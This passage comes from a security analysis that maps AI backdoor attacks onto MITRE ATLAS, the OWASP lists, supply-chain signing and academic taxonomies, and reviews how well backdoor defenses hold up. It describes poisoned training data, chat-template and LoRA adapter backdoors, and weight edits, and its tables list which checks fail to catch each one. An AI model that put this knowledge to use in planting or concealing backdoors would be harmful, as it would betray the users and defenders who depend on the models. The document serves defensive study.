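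The table also helps in choosing a defense. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that split the training data into separate subsets, train a model on each and combine the models. Suppose a company trains 100 models this way and takes a majority vote. Ten poisoned images can affect at most ten models, so if 70 models would have given the correct label without the poison, at least 60 still will. This holds whether or not the input contains a trigger, so the method can protect against both kinds of attack in the top row. It would not guarantee protection against the invented sticker attack, because 500 poisoned images could affect all 100 models. It also offers no protection if someone edits the models after training.

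Trigger reconstruction, in which a program searches a finished model for a pattern that produces the attacker's label, suits the left-hand column instead. It doesn't require the training data, so it can in principle find a backdoor made by poisoning or by weight edits, if the program can search for that kind of trigger. It wouldn't help with the poisoned spam filter, which has no trigger.

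## How do backdoors map onto MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and supply-chain frameworks?

The research taxonomies cover backdoors but not the stolen passwords and ordinary malware that a company's security team also has to deal with. MITRE, a US nonprofit, publishes ATLAS, a catalog that describes attacks on AI in the same terms used for other computer attacks. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, ranks the main risks of AI applications. Supply-chain security adds methods for checking where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it.

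### Tactics and techniques

ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), which includes changes made on July 31, has 16 tactics. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI based on that release, also lists 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 68 case studies. MITRE updates ATLAS about once a month, so names and counts change quickly.

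One attack usually involves several ATLAS tactics. If an attacker buys expired web domains that an image dataset links to and puts poisoned images there, that is "resource development". When a developer downloads the images, the attacker gains "initial access". Training on them counts as "persistence", because the effect stays in the model after the images are gone. Adding the trigger to an input later is "AI attack staging". Vectra AI cites a 2023 estimate that spending $60 on domains would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

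Many academic schemes sort attacks by stage in a model's life, but these tactics do not correspond to such stages. The ATLAS data file attaches life-cycle phases to defenses instead, so a defender can look up when to apply a defense but not when a particular attack enters the model. For example, the phases listed for cleaning the training data include "data preparation", and those for code signing include "deployment".

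### Backdoors in ATLAS

The table lists the entries closest to a backdoor. Every code in ATLAS starts with "AML.", which the table leaves out.

| Entry | What it covers | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| T0010.000 Hardware | Tampering with the supply of chips and devices | Feasible |
| T0010.001 AI Software | Compromised frameworks, packages and tools | Realized |
| T0010.002 Data | Compromised datasets and labeling services | Realized |
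| T0010.003 Model | Compromised models from outside sources | Realized |
| T0010.004 Container Registry | Replaced software packages, which may contain models | Demonstrated |
| T0010.005 AI Agent Tool | Compromised tools that agents use | Realized |
| T0018.000 Poison AI Model | Changed weights, whatever the method | Demonstrated |
| T0018.001 Modify AI Model Architecture | Added or removed layers and operations | Demonstrated |
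| T0018.002 Embed Malware | Malicious code in a model file | Realized |
| T0018.003 Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Changed templates, tokenizer settings and similar parts | Demonstrated |
| T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Altered examples, labels or feedback | Realized |
| T0043.004 Insert Backdoor Trigger | Adding the trigger to an input | Demonstrated |
| T0115.000 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | Releasing a poisoned dataset | Demonstrated |
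| T0115.001 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | Releasing a poisoned model | Realized |
| T0115.002 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools | Releasing a poisoned tool | Realized |

The T0010 entries ("AI Supply Chain Compromise") describe how the attacker's work reaches the victim, and the T0018 entries ("Manipulate AI Model") describe what the attacker changes. Classifying a backdoor in a downloaded model therefore takes one entry from each group. The T0115 entries cover the attacker's preparations. According to Vectra AI, MITRE created them on July 31 by merging three older techniques, so earlier documents may contain codes that no longer exist.

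A model trained on poisoned data fits two MITRE ATLAS entries. T0020 covers changes to the data, and T0018.000 covers changes to the weights. MITRE says an attacker can change the weights by editing them directly, fine-tuning, "training the model on poisoned data" or interfering with training in some other way. T0018.000 therefore combines data poisoning and weight edits, which most academic schemes separate.

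A defender therefore has to know which kind of attack is involved before choosing from MITRE's defenses for T0018.000. Vectra AI reports that these include both cleaning the training data and code signing. Cleaning the data would not have helped against Tanveer's edits to finished weights, and signing a finished model does not remove the effect of poisoned images.

The July 31 revision also brought the wording closer to the usual definition of a backdoor. In an earlier version of T0020, preserved in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, a backdoor trigger later activates the planted weakness. That wording excluded poisoning without a trigger, such as the spam-filter attack. In the current version, a backdoor is one possible result of poisoning, along with targeted errors and a general loss of performance.

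An earlier version of MITRE ATLAS's entry T0018, *Manipulate AI Model*, mentions weights, architecture and malware. The new version adds prompt construction. T0018.003, which dates from the same day, covers chat-template backdoors like the one Fogel and colleagues built. MITRE now describes the target as a model "or its bundled components", so the entry applies whether the backdoor is in the weights or elsewhere in the package. According to a related entry on unsafe files (T0011.000), an attack can use features the software intentionally supports and need not exploit a flaw.

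The new T0018 text also says that a manipulated model may misbehave only for "selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions". Deployment conditions could include quantization or compilation, but ATLAS has no separate field for when a backdoor becomes active.

The entry for triggers is much narrower. MITRE limits Insert Backdoor Trigger to predictive AI and describes the trigger as "perceptual", which suits a sticker or a sound better than a phrase that activates a language model. MITRE also assumes that the attacker adds the trigger, whereas in the sneaker-shopping example an ordinary customer does. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists two additions with similar names, "LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered" and "Activation Triggers". They belong to the entries on prompt injection and on discovering an agent's settings, so neither describes a link between trigger and behavior that training created.

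### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if somebody has used it in an exercise or against a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that MITRE added a filter for these labels to help users prioritize. None of the academic schemes described so far has comparable labels, so they do not distinguish attacks that have worked only in a laboratory from attacks that criminals use.

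However, each label applies to a whole entry, which can include very different attacks. T0020 is labeled "realized", but the three real poisoning incidents in the NIST report had no reported trigger. Publishing poisoned models is also labeled "realized", and real cases include ordinary malware. Vectra AI describes a Hugging Face repository that reached the top of the site's trending list in spring 2026, with about 244,000 downloads. Its model-loading code installed a program that steals browser passwords. The theft involved no trigger and did not depend on what the model had learned.

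The entries that best fit a backdoor in the weights or the architecture, T0018.000 and T0018.001, are only labeled "demonstrated", so someone looking up a backdoor made by data poisoning will find "realized" under T0020 but "demonstrated" under T0018.000. The lower label is the better guide to backdoors because T0020 also covers a lot of other poisoning.

"Realized" also does not measure how often an attack happens. Vectra AI searched several large surveys, including Stanford's 2026 AI Index and the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity outlook, for figures on how often data poisoning happens and found none.

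### The OWASP lists

OWASP ranks risks instead of breaking attacks into steps. OWASP (2026) published its current top ten for language-model applications in August 2026. A community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

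Two entries in OWASP's 2026 edition cover installing a backdoor. Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) includes tampering with fine-tuning, and its predecessor, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, explicitly mentioned backdoors and triggers. Supply Chain (LLM04) covers outside components, including downloaded files that users wrongly trust. A downloaded model with a backdoor falls under both. The codes need a year because LLM04 changed from poisoning in 2025 to supply chain in 2026.

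The 2026 definition of poisoning, which Vectra AI quotes, covers manipulation by an adversary "or unsafe process". Faulty software that mislabels every picture containing jeans would therefore count as poisoning, even though nobody meant to install a backdoor.

Other entries describe the harm a backdoor does once it is active:

| Payload | OWASP entry |
|---|---|
| The model reveals private data | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
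| An agent takes a harmful action with its tools | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
| The output never ends | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |
| The model gives plausible false answers | LLM07 Misinformation |

An analyst who sees only stolen data may file the incident under LLM02 without discovering that a backdoor caused it, so poisoning's fifth-place ranking is weak evidence about how common backdoors are.

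The invented traffic-sign classifier does not belong on this list because it is not a language model. OWASP also has a 2023 draft Machine Learning Security Top 10, which, according to Vectra AI, lists data poisoning and model poisoning separately.

CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first OWASP list for agents to December 9, 2025. According to Invicti, the current LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, and the agent list covers a model that acts, with tools and memory. Three entries on the agent list are close to the attacks discussed earlier. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers compromised models, tools and prompts from suppliers. Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) fits the malicious calendar rule that Huang and colleagues planted in an agent's notes, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) fits a payload that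 calls a tool. None of the ten titles mentions training, so a backdoor that a developer accidentally trains into an agent fits best under LLM05 on the LLM list.

Translating between OWASP and ATLAS takes some work. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 language-model list covers nine outside frameworks, but Vectra AI points out that it links poisoning only to ATLAS tactics, not to particular techniques. OWASP's broader *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

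*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compared 52 ATLAS case studies with the OWASP Top 10 and found substantial but uneven agreement. One gap was that OWASP does not cover attackers' preparation. For example, ATLAS has an entry for publishing a poisoned dataset, but in OWASP a risk arises only when an application uses the data.

### What signatures and provenance can establish

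A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. MITRE recommends that users check the hashes of AI files before using the files. This check doesn't help if the attacker controls the web page that lists the correct hash. With a digital signature, the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that whoever held the private key signed this exact file.

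ATLAS includes a case study of an exposure that signatures would help with. According to Vectra AI, a 2023 exercise found more than 8,000 misconfigured private container registries (stores of packaged software) open to the internet. About 70% of them gave outsiders write access, and more than 1,000 AI models were accessible. An attacker could have replaced a model with a backdoored copy. A company that checked signatures before loading its models would have rejected the copy.

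Provenance is a record of how a file was made. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for producing such records when software is built. Its first build level requires a record. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate each build so that it cannot forge its own record. A developer can treat training as a build, with the code, settings and data as inputs and the weights as the output.

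Such a record would reveal weights edited after training, because their hash would no longer match. But a hired trainer who controls the service could record a false history. An outsider also can't easily check the record by repeating the training. Some software produces an identical file when it is rebuilt, but training usually involves random choices and arithmetic that varies slightly between runs.

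According to SC Media, OWASP advises keeping a signed bill of materials for AI, an inventory of every model, plug-in, adapter, training file and outside dependency. If a dataset is later found to be poisoned, the developer can use the inventory to find every model that used it. But the inventory does not show which files are poisoned. For example, it would list the files that held the 250 poisoned documents in a 2025 experiment cited by Vectra AI without identifying them as harmful. Those documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the payload was only gibberish.

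The sticker attack could pass all of these checks. The company's dataset has the expected hash, the training record accurately identifies it, and the company signs the finished model. The signature only shows that the file is the one the company released, so the 50,000 training images could still include poisoned ones.

An attacker who edits a chat template and uploads the model under a new name can also give it a valid signature, so users have to check whose signature it is. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that hosting platforms sign models too. This would make later tampering easier to notice, but a platform that signed every upload would also sign models that were already backdoored.

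### A backdoored adapter in all three frameworks

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in an adapter for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. LoRA is a common way to train adapters, which are typically 1 to 2% of the size of the full model, according to Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026). The model was adapted to detect prompt injections. Poisoning a small fraction of the training examples made the backdoor about as reliable as it could be, without reducing accuracy on clean inputs. The trigger in the training data was a reference to one particular RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, but the trained model reacted to references to any RFC.

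Suppose an attacker published this adapter and a company used it to screen messages before they reached an agent. In ATLAS, the attack would look like this:

| Step | Entry | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker poisons the training examples | T0020 | Persistence |
| The attacker trains the adapter on them | T0018.000 | AI attack staging, persistence |
| The attacker publishes the adapter | T0115.001 | Resource development |
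| The company downloads it | T0010.003 | Initial access |
| The company runs it | T0011.000 | Execution |
| The attacker sends a message that mentions an RFC | T0043.004 | AI attack staging |

The tactics are in an unusual order because the attacker finishes the poisoning before choosing a victim, whereas persistence normally comes after an attacker has gained access to a victim's system. The last row fits only because the model classifies messages, which makes it predictive AI even though it is built on a language model. If an adapter with the same trigger generated text instead, the row would have no exact entry.

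In OWASP's terms, the poisoned training belongs under LLM05 and the download under LLM04. If the backdoor makes the detector miss an injection, the agent also faces Prompt Injection (LLM01). The entries for the damage would depend on the payload. In Red Hat's demonstration of a backdoored adapter, a tool simulated the theft of invented pharmaceutical data by writing only to a local file. The simulated harm fits LLM02.

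The published adapter would probably pass supply-chain checks. The attacker can sign it, and the signature on the original Qwen model stays valid because the adapter is a separate file. A bill of materials would show that the company uses the adapter, which would help after someone else discovered the backdoor. If the attacker had replaced an honest publisher's adapter with this one, the signature check would have failed.

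Finding the backdoor before then requires testing the model's behavior, and MITRE's recommended defenses include tests for backdoor triggers. This backdoor is easier to find because any RFC reference could activate it, not just the one in the poisoned data, but the tester would still have to think of trying one.

### From installation channel to framework entry

The table lists the six installation channels, then four routes that leave the model's stored weights and structure unchanged. "Gap" means no entry clearly describes the route, or the supply-chain checks cannot detect the backdoor.

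| Where the attacker acts | ATLAS | OWASP | Signatures and provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | T0020; T0010.002 for an outside labeling service | LLM05 | Gap: a signed dataset can contain false labels |
| Training inputs | T0020 | LLM05 | Gap: a signed dataset can contain poisoned examples |
| Training randomness | T0018.000, as interference with training | LLM05, by its general wording | Gap: a record of the random numbers does not show how someone chose them |
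| Training code | T0010.001, T0018.000 | LLM04, LLM05 | Can identify the code, which someone still has to read |
| Weights | T0018.000 | LLM05; LLM04 if downloaded | Can detect edits made after signing |
| Structure | T0018.001 | LLM05; LLM04 if downloaded | Can detect changes made after signing |
| Chat template | T0018.003 | LLM04; ASI04 for agents | Can detect changes if the signature covers the template |
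| Compiler | T0010.001, which does not mention compilers | LLM04 | Can identify the compiler, which someone still has to inspect |
| Chip | T0010.000 | Gap: LLM04 at most | Gap: checking a file does not test the chip |
| Bits in memory | Gap: T0018.000 is closest but does not mention memory | Gap | Gap: the signed file on disk does not change |

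## What do these classifications reveal, and what do they hide?

Applying several schemes to the same attacks shows what each scheme captures and misses. This section uses five attacks from earlier sections: BadNets, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's malicious loss code, the bit flips calculated by Rakin and colleagues, Tanveer's weight edits to the downloadable model Phi-2, and the chat-template backdoor by Fogel and colleagues.

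### Five attacks in four schemes

| Attack | Gao and colleagues | Li and colleagues | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Two places: outsourcing and pretrained models | Poisoning-based | Backdoor poisoning | Two places: T0020 (training data) and T0018.000 (weights) |
| Malicious loss code | Code poisoning | Poisoning-based | Backdoor poisoning, through control of the source code | T0010.001 (compromised software) and T0018.000 |
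| Bit flips | Post-deployment | Non-poisoning, weights-oriented | No clear place | No clear place; T0018.000 is closest |
| Weight edits to Phi-2 | Pretrained models | Non-poisoning, weights-oriented | Two places: supply-chain model poisoning, or backdoor poisoning by its effect | T0018.000, and T0010.003 if a victim downloads the model |
| Chat template | No clear place; pretrained models are closest | Non-poisoning, but in neither sub-class | No clear place | T0018.003 |

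Both surveys explicitly classify BadNets and the loss-code and bit-flip attacks. Most of the other entries are inferences from each scheme's definitions, and another reader could dispute some of them.

The schemes come closest to agreeing on BadNets and the weight edits. Li and colleagues, NIST and MITRE all treat BadNets as data poisoning and the weight edits as a change to the model. Gao and colleagues sort by the attacker's point of access, so their labels differ from the others but don't contradict them.

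A classification can list an attack twice for good or bad reasons. The attack on loss code has two ATLAS codes, one for how it reaches the victim and one for what it changes. The two ATLAS codes for BadNets both describe the same poisoning. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, BadNets appears twice because the table lists papers, and the BadNets paper contains two attacks, one by a hired trainer and one on a network that a customer later adapts.

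Both surveys probably have no class for templates because of their age. They first appeared in 2020, and MITRE added its entry for templates in July 2026. NIST and MITRE lack a clear place for bit flips, but age does not explain that gap, since Rakin and colleagues described bit flips in 2019.

These differences affect which defenses a reader finds. Gao and colleagues list defenses that might work for each attack surface. They recommend inspecting the stored training data only for data-collection attacks. For outsourcing and pretrained models, they suggest scanning the model before use, monitoring the model or its inputs during use, or trying to remove a backdoor without first checking for one. Because the suggestions are the same for these two surfaces, listing BadNets under both does no harm.

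However, Li and colleagues point out that a BadNets attacker can also simply publish a poisoned dataset. The company in the invented traffic-sign example faces a similar attack. If its staff looked up "BadNets" in the table by Gao and colleagues, they would find no suggestion to inspect their data, even though it contains the stickers.

Li and colleagues put the bit flips and the edits to Phi-2 in the same sub-class because both change weights. A user could find the Phi-2 edits by comparing the downloaded file with the original, but this would miss bits that an attacker flips later. Gao and colleagues separate these cases, which is more useful for someone choosing when to check a model. Under their scheme, the same weight edit is a pretrained-model attack if the attacker makes it before publication and a post-deployment attack if the attacker makes it on the victim's computer. For post-deployment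 attacks, they suggest only checks during use.

### Has classification guided defense?

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. They recorded when each defense acts and how its inventors tested it.

| Feature | Share of defenses or papers |
|---|---|
| Acts after training | Nearly 60% |
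| Acts during training | 33% |
| Acts before training, or combines stages | Less than 5% |
| Considers an attacker who adapts to the defense | About 58% |
| Uses MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images | About 73% |
| Uses ImageNet-1K, a large set of photographs | About 20% |
| Reports how stealthy the attacks are | 9 of 183 papers |
| Reports running time | About 5% |

According to the paper's introduction, researchers "almost never" test defenses against adaptive attackers. That is hard to reconcile with the count of 58%, which is the better guide. The figure was 67% at the security conferences and 55% at the AI conferences.

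Abad and colleagues argue that the focus on finished models neglects stages at which a defense could be more effective. But researchers who want a widely usable defense have good reason to work on finished models. Defenses for these models can also be used in the other scenarios that Li and colleagues describe, while a method for cleaning datasets is useless to someone who has only the model.

The choice of test attacks is harder to justify. The two most common, BadNets and Blend, are both from 2017, and the newest of the top five is from 2021. Most of the attacks use false labels and visible triggers. A defense that scans finished models should be able to handle backdoors made by editing weights as well as by poisoning data, but the usual tests cover only poisoning. Li and colleagues had already observed in their survey that most defenses target poisoning-based attacks. Giving weight attacks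 their own class evidently did not lead many researchers to test against them.

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 defenses themselves against five attacks, using four kinds of network and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, and the 2,798 successful runs they analyzed took more than 170 days of computing.

The table shows results for five of the defenses with 1% of the training data poisoned. The figures are averages over attacks and networks, excluding failed runs. A good defense has high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate.

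| Defense | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 64.8% | 36.7% | No result | No result |
| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BadExpert | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defense that stopped the attacks and left the model usable. The others either left the backdoor working or made the model unusable. NAD and PDB had done best on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet-1K, NAD reduced accuracy to almost zero and PDB did not finish within ten hours.

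Metasift's success did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where it lowered clean accuracy to about 13% even when there was no attack. The same networks averaged about 80% without a defense. A defense's good result on one dataset, large or small, is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

The experiments used each defense's default settings, which the paper acknowledges probably made several defenses look worse than they are. The results show that most of these defenses do not work on a new dataset without adjustment, though careful tuning might make some of them work.

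In a smaller test, three backdoor detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks, which use false labels, but missed successful Narcissus attacks, which keep labels correct. Whether an attack uses false labels may therefore help predict how hard it is to detect, although Narcissus also uses a different kind of trigger.

All five attacks in these experiments work through training. BadNets is the only one that also appears in the comparison of schemes, so the results provide little evidence about defenses against malicious loss code, edited weights, bit flips or templates.

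Abad and colleagues define backdoors as "training-time attacks", but a few sentences later they list directly altering a model's weights as one way to install them. This inconsistency affects their recommendation for more work on defenses that act before or during training. The recommendation fits their definition, but such defenses cannot stop someone from editing the weights after training is finished.

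Their review also shows why classification is useful, because sorting the defenses by stage and the test attacks by labeling strategy revealed gaps that a count of papers would have missed. For the same reason, they advise researchers to choose attacks from different categories instead of adding more of the same kind.

### What the categories leave out

None of the four schemes classifies attacks by the effort they require, although this varies widely. Editing Phi-2 took only minutes, whereas Gao and colleagues note in their text that a bit-flip attacker needs expert skills. Their summary table has no column for effort.

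These classifications also don't show how likely an attack is. Even MITRE's maturity labels don't show how often attackers use a technique, and sorting attacks by class gives a rare laboratory attack as much space as a common criminal one.

Gao and colleagues consider the number of victims, and they describe attacks through code poisoning, pretrained models and public data as wide-reaching. The table leaves this out, so someone reading only its success ratings might worry most about a hired trainer. But an attack that works 98% of the time against one company can do less harm than one that works 60% of the time against a thousand.

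Some attacks depend on events at several stages. Gao and colleagues describe a "latent" backdoor in a published face-recognition network. The attacker links the trigger to the network's internal features for a particular person, then removes that person from the list of possible labels. The backdoor is incomplete until a customer adds the same person and retrains the network. A scanner that checks each label for a trigger finds nothing in the published version, because the target label isn't there yet. Gao and colleagues put the attack under pretrained models, a category that identifies the supplier but hides the customer's part in completing the backdoor.

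Abbasi and colleagues describe two other combinations. In a 2024 attack, the attacker flips bits in memory while the victim is fine-tuning a model, so a hardware fault installs the backdoor during training. A 2021 attack called AdvTrojan works only if the attacker both poisons the model and adds a specially computed change to the input. A defender who looks for only one of these parts may underestimate the attack.

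Most schemes also include little about what the defender can see. The three scenarios by Li and colleagues are an exception, because they show the defender's control shrinking as the attacker's grows. Gao and colleagues add that companies often outsource training because they lack expertise or computing power, so defenders tend to have the fewest resources when the attacker has the most control.

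Many defenses are probably impractical for a customer who hired a trainer because training was too expensive. Abad and colleagues found that defenses commonly require additional models, which the defender often has to train from scratch.

In federated learning, the server isn't allowed to see the participants' data. Gao and colleagues found only one defense that might work without any data. It reconstructs training examples from the model, which partly defeats the purpose of keeping the data private.

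### Starting from what the attacker must compromise

In *Threat Modeling for AI* (May 2025), Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of the chipmaker Intel propose starting from a system's assets, the things worth protecting, instead of from a list of attacks. They object that frameworks such as ATLAS require a security team to go through its whole product again for each new attack. The team also often can't inspect the systems that produced the datasets and models it uses.

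They distinguish eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, settings, the criteria for testing a model, and the test results. For each asset, they grade an attacker's ability to read it and to write to it, with four degrees of each, and they also consider whether the attacker could make it unavailable. One degree of writing, "contribute", means adding material without being able to read or change the rest, as when someone supplies a few photographs to a large dataset.

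The security team first lists every ability an attacker could gain over each asset. The team then compares this list with a catalog that records the minimum each attack requires. Let F be the set of abilities an attacker could gain and R(t) the set that attack t requires. The attack is possible if

for every (asset, r) in R(t), there is some (asset, c) in F such that c implies r.

Here r and c are abilities over the same asset, and a stronger ability implies some weaker ones. For example, someone who can change part of a dataset can also contribute to it.

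The catalog entry for a backdoor has two requirements:

R(backdoor) = {(training dataset, contribute), (inputs during use, make limited changes)}.

In the invented traffic-sign case, the attack is possible because the attacker supplies images to the dataset and can put stickers on real signs. If the company's staff later find another way an attacker could alter the dataset, they can add it to F. When researchers discover a new attack, the staff can check its requirements against the existing list.

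This method can record some of the combinations that a single stage label hides, because one catalog entry can list requirements from several stages. It also lets specialists work separately. For example, a hardware engineer can record that a fault would let an attacker change a model's weights while it is in use, even if the engineer doesn't know which attacks on AI that makes possible.

The backdoor entry is too narrow, however, because it requires access to the training dataset. Bit flips, Tanveer's edits and the template attack don't need that access, and the template attack fits better as a way of adding text to the model's input. Of the five attacks, the entry covers only BadNets and, less directly, the malicious loss code. The loss code does much the same thing as a compromised program that alters training data just before use, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count as access to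 the dataset. A company whose training data was completely secure could wrongly conclude from the entry that it faced no risk of backdoors.

Requiring the attacker to change inputs causes a similar problem. If the trigger is a customer's request for sneakers, the attacker doesn't need to change the input.

More catalog entries would fix both problems. One entry might require changes to the model parameters, and another might drop the requirement about inputs. But somebody would have to think of each attack route first, so the method still depends on a good list of attacks. It makes the list easier to apply to a product but doesn't reduce the work of compiling it.

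Teams using this approach must also judge outside suppliers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that a team could place more trust in a model if its producer has a good reputation or many people use it. Popularity is weak evidence, since the Hugging Face repository that installed a password stealer had been downloaded many times. The paper's two case studies, a document-search system and a coding agent, illustrate the method but do not test whether it finds threats that other frameworks miss. The method grades attackers' abilities only by kind, so it does not consider cost or likelihood.

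Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend using their approach alongside ATLAS and suggest that ATLAS could list the assets each attack requires.

### Different schemes for different purposes

Supporters of the existing schemes can reply that a taxonomy built for one purpose need not serve others. Li and colleagues wanted to help researchers understand the properties and limits of each method, and an attack's cost has little to do with that. Gao and colleagues wanted to show what attackers can do at each point of access. MITRE needs entries that security teams can use to describe an incident from start to finish. A single scheme that also covered cost, victims and the defender's access would be cumbersome, and some of its entries would soon be out of date.

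This is a good answer to complaints about missing columns, and it explains why an attack can reasonably belong to different classes in different schemes. But it doesn't justify a definition that excludes attacks the scheme is supposed to cover, as a backdoor entry does if it requires access to the training data.

The reply is also weaker when people use a scheme for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Vassilev expects companies to build compliance products around NIST's index of codes. Such a product could check every code in the index without prompting a company to compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy.
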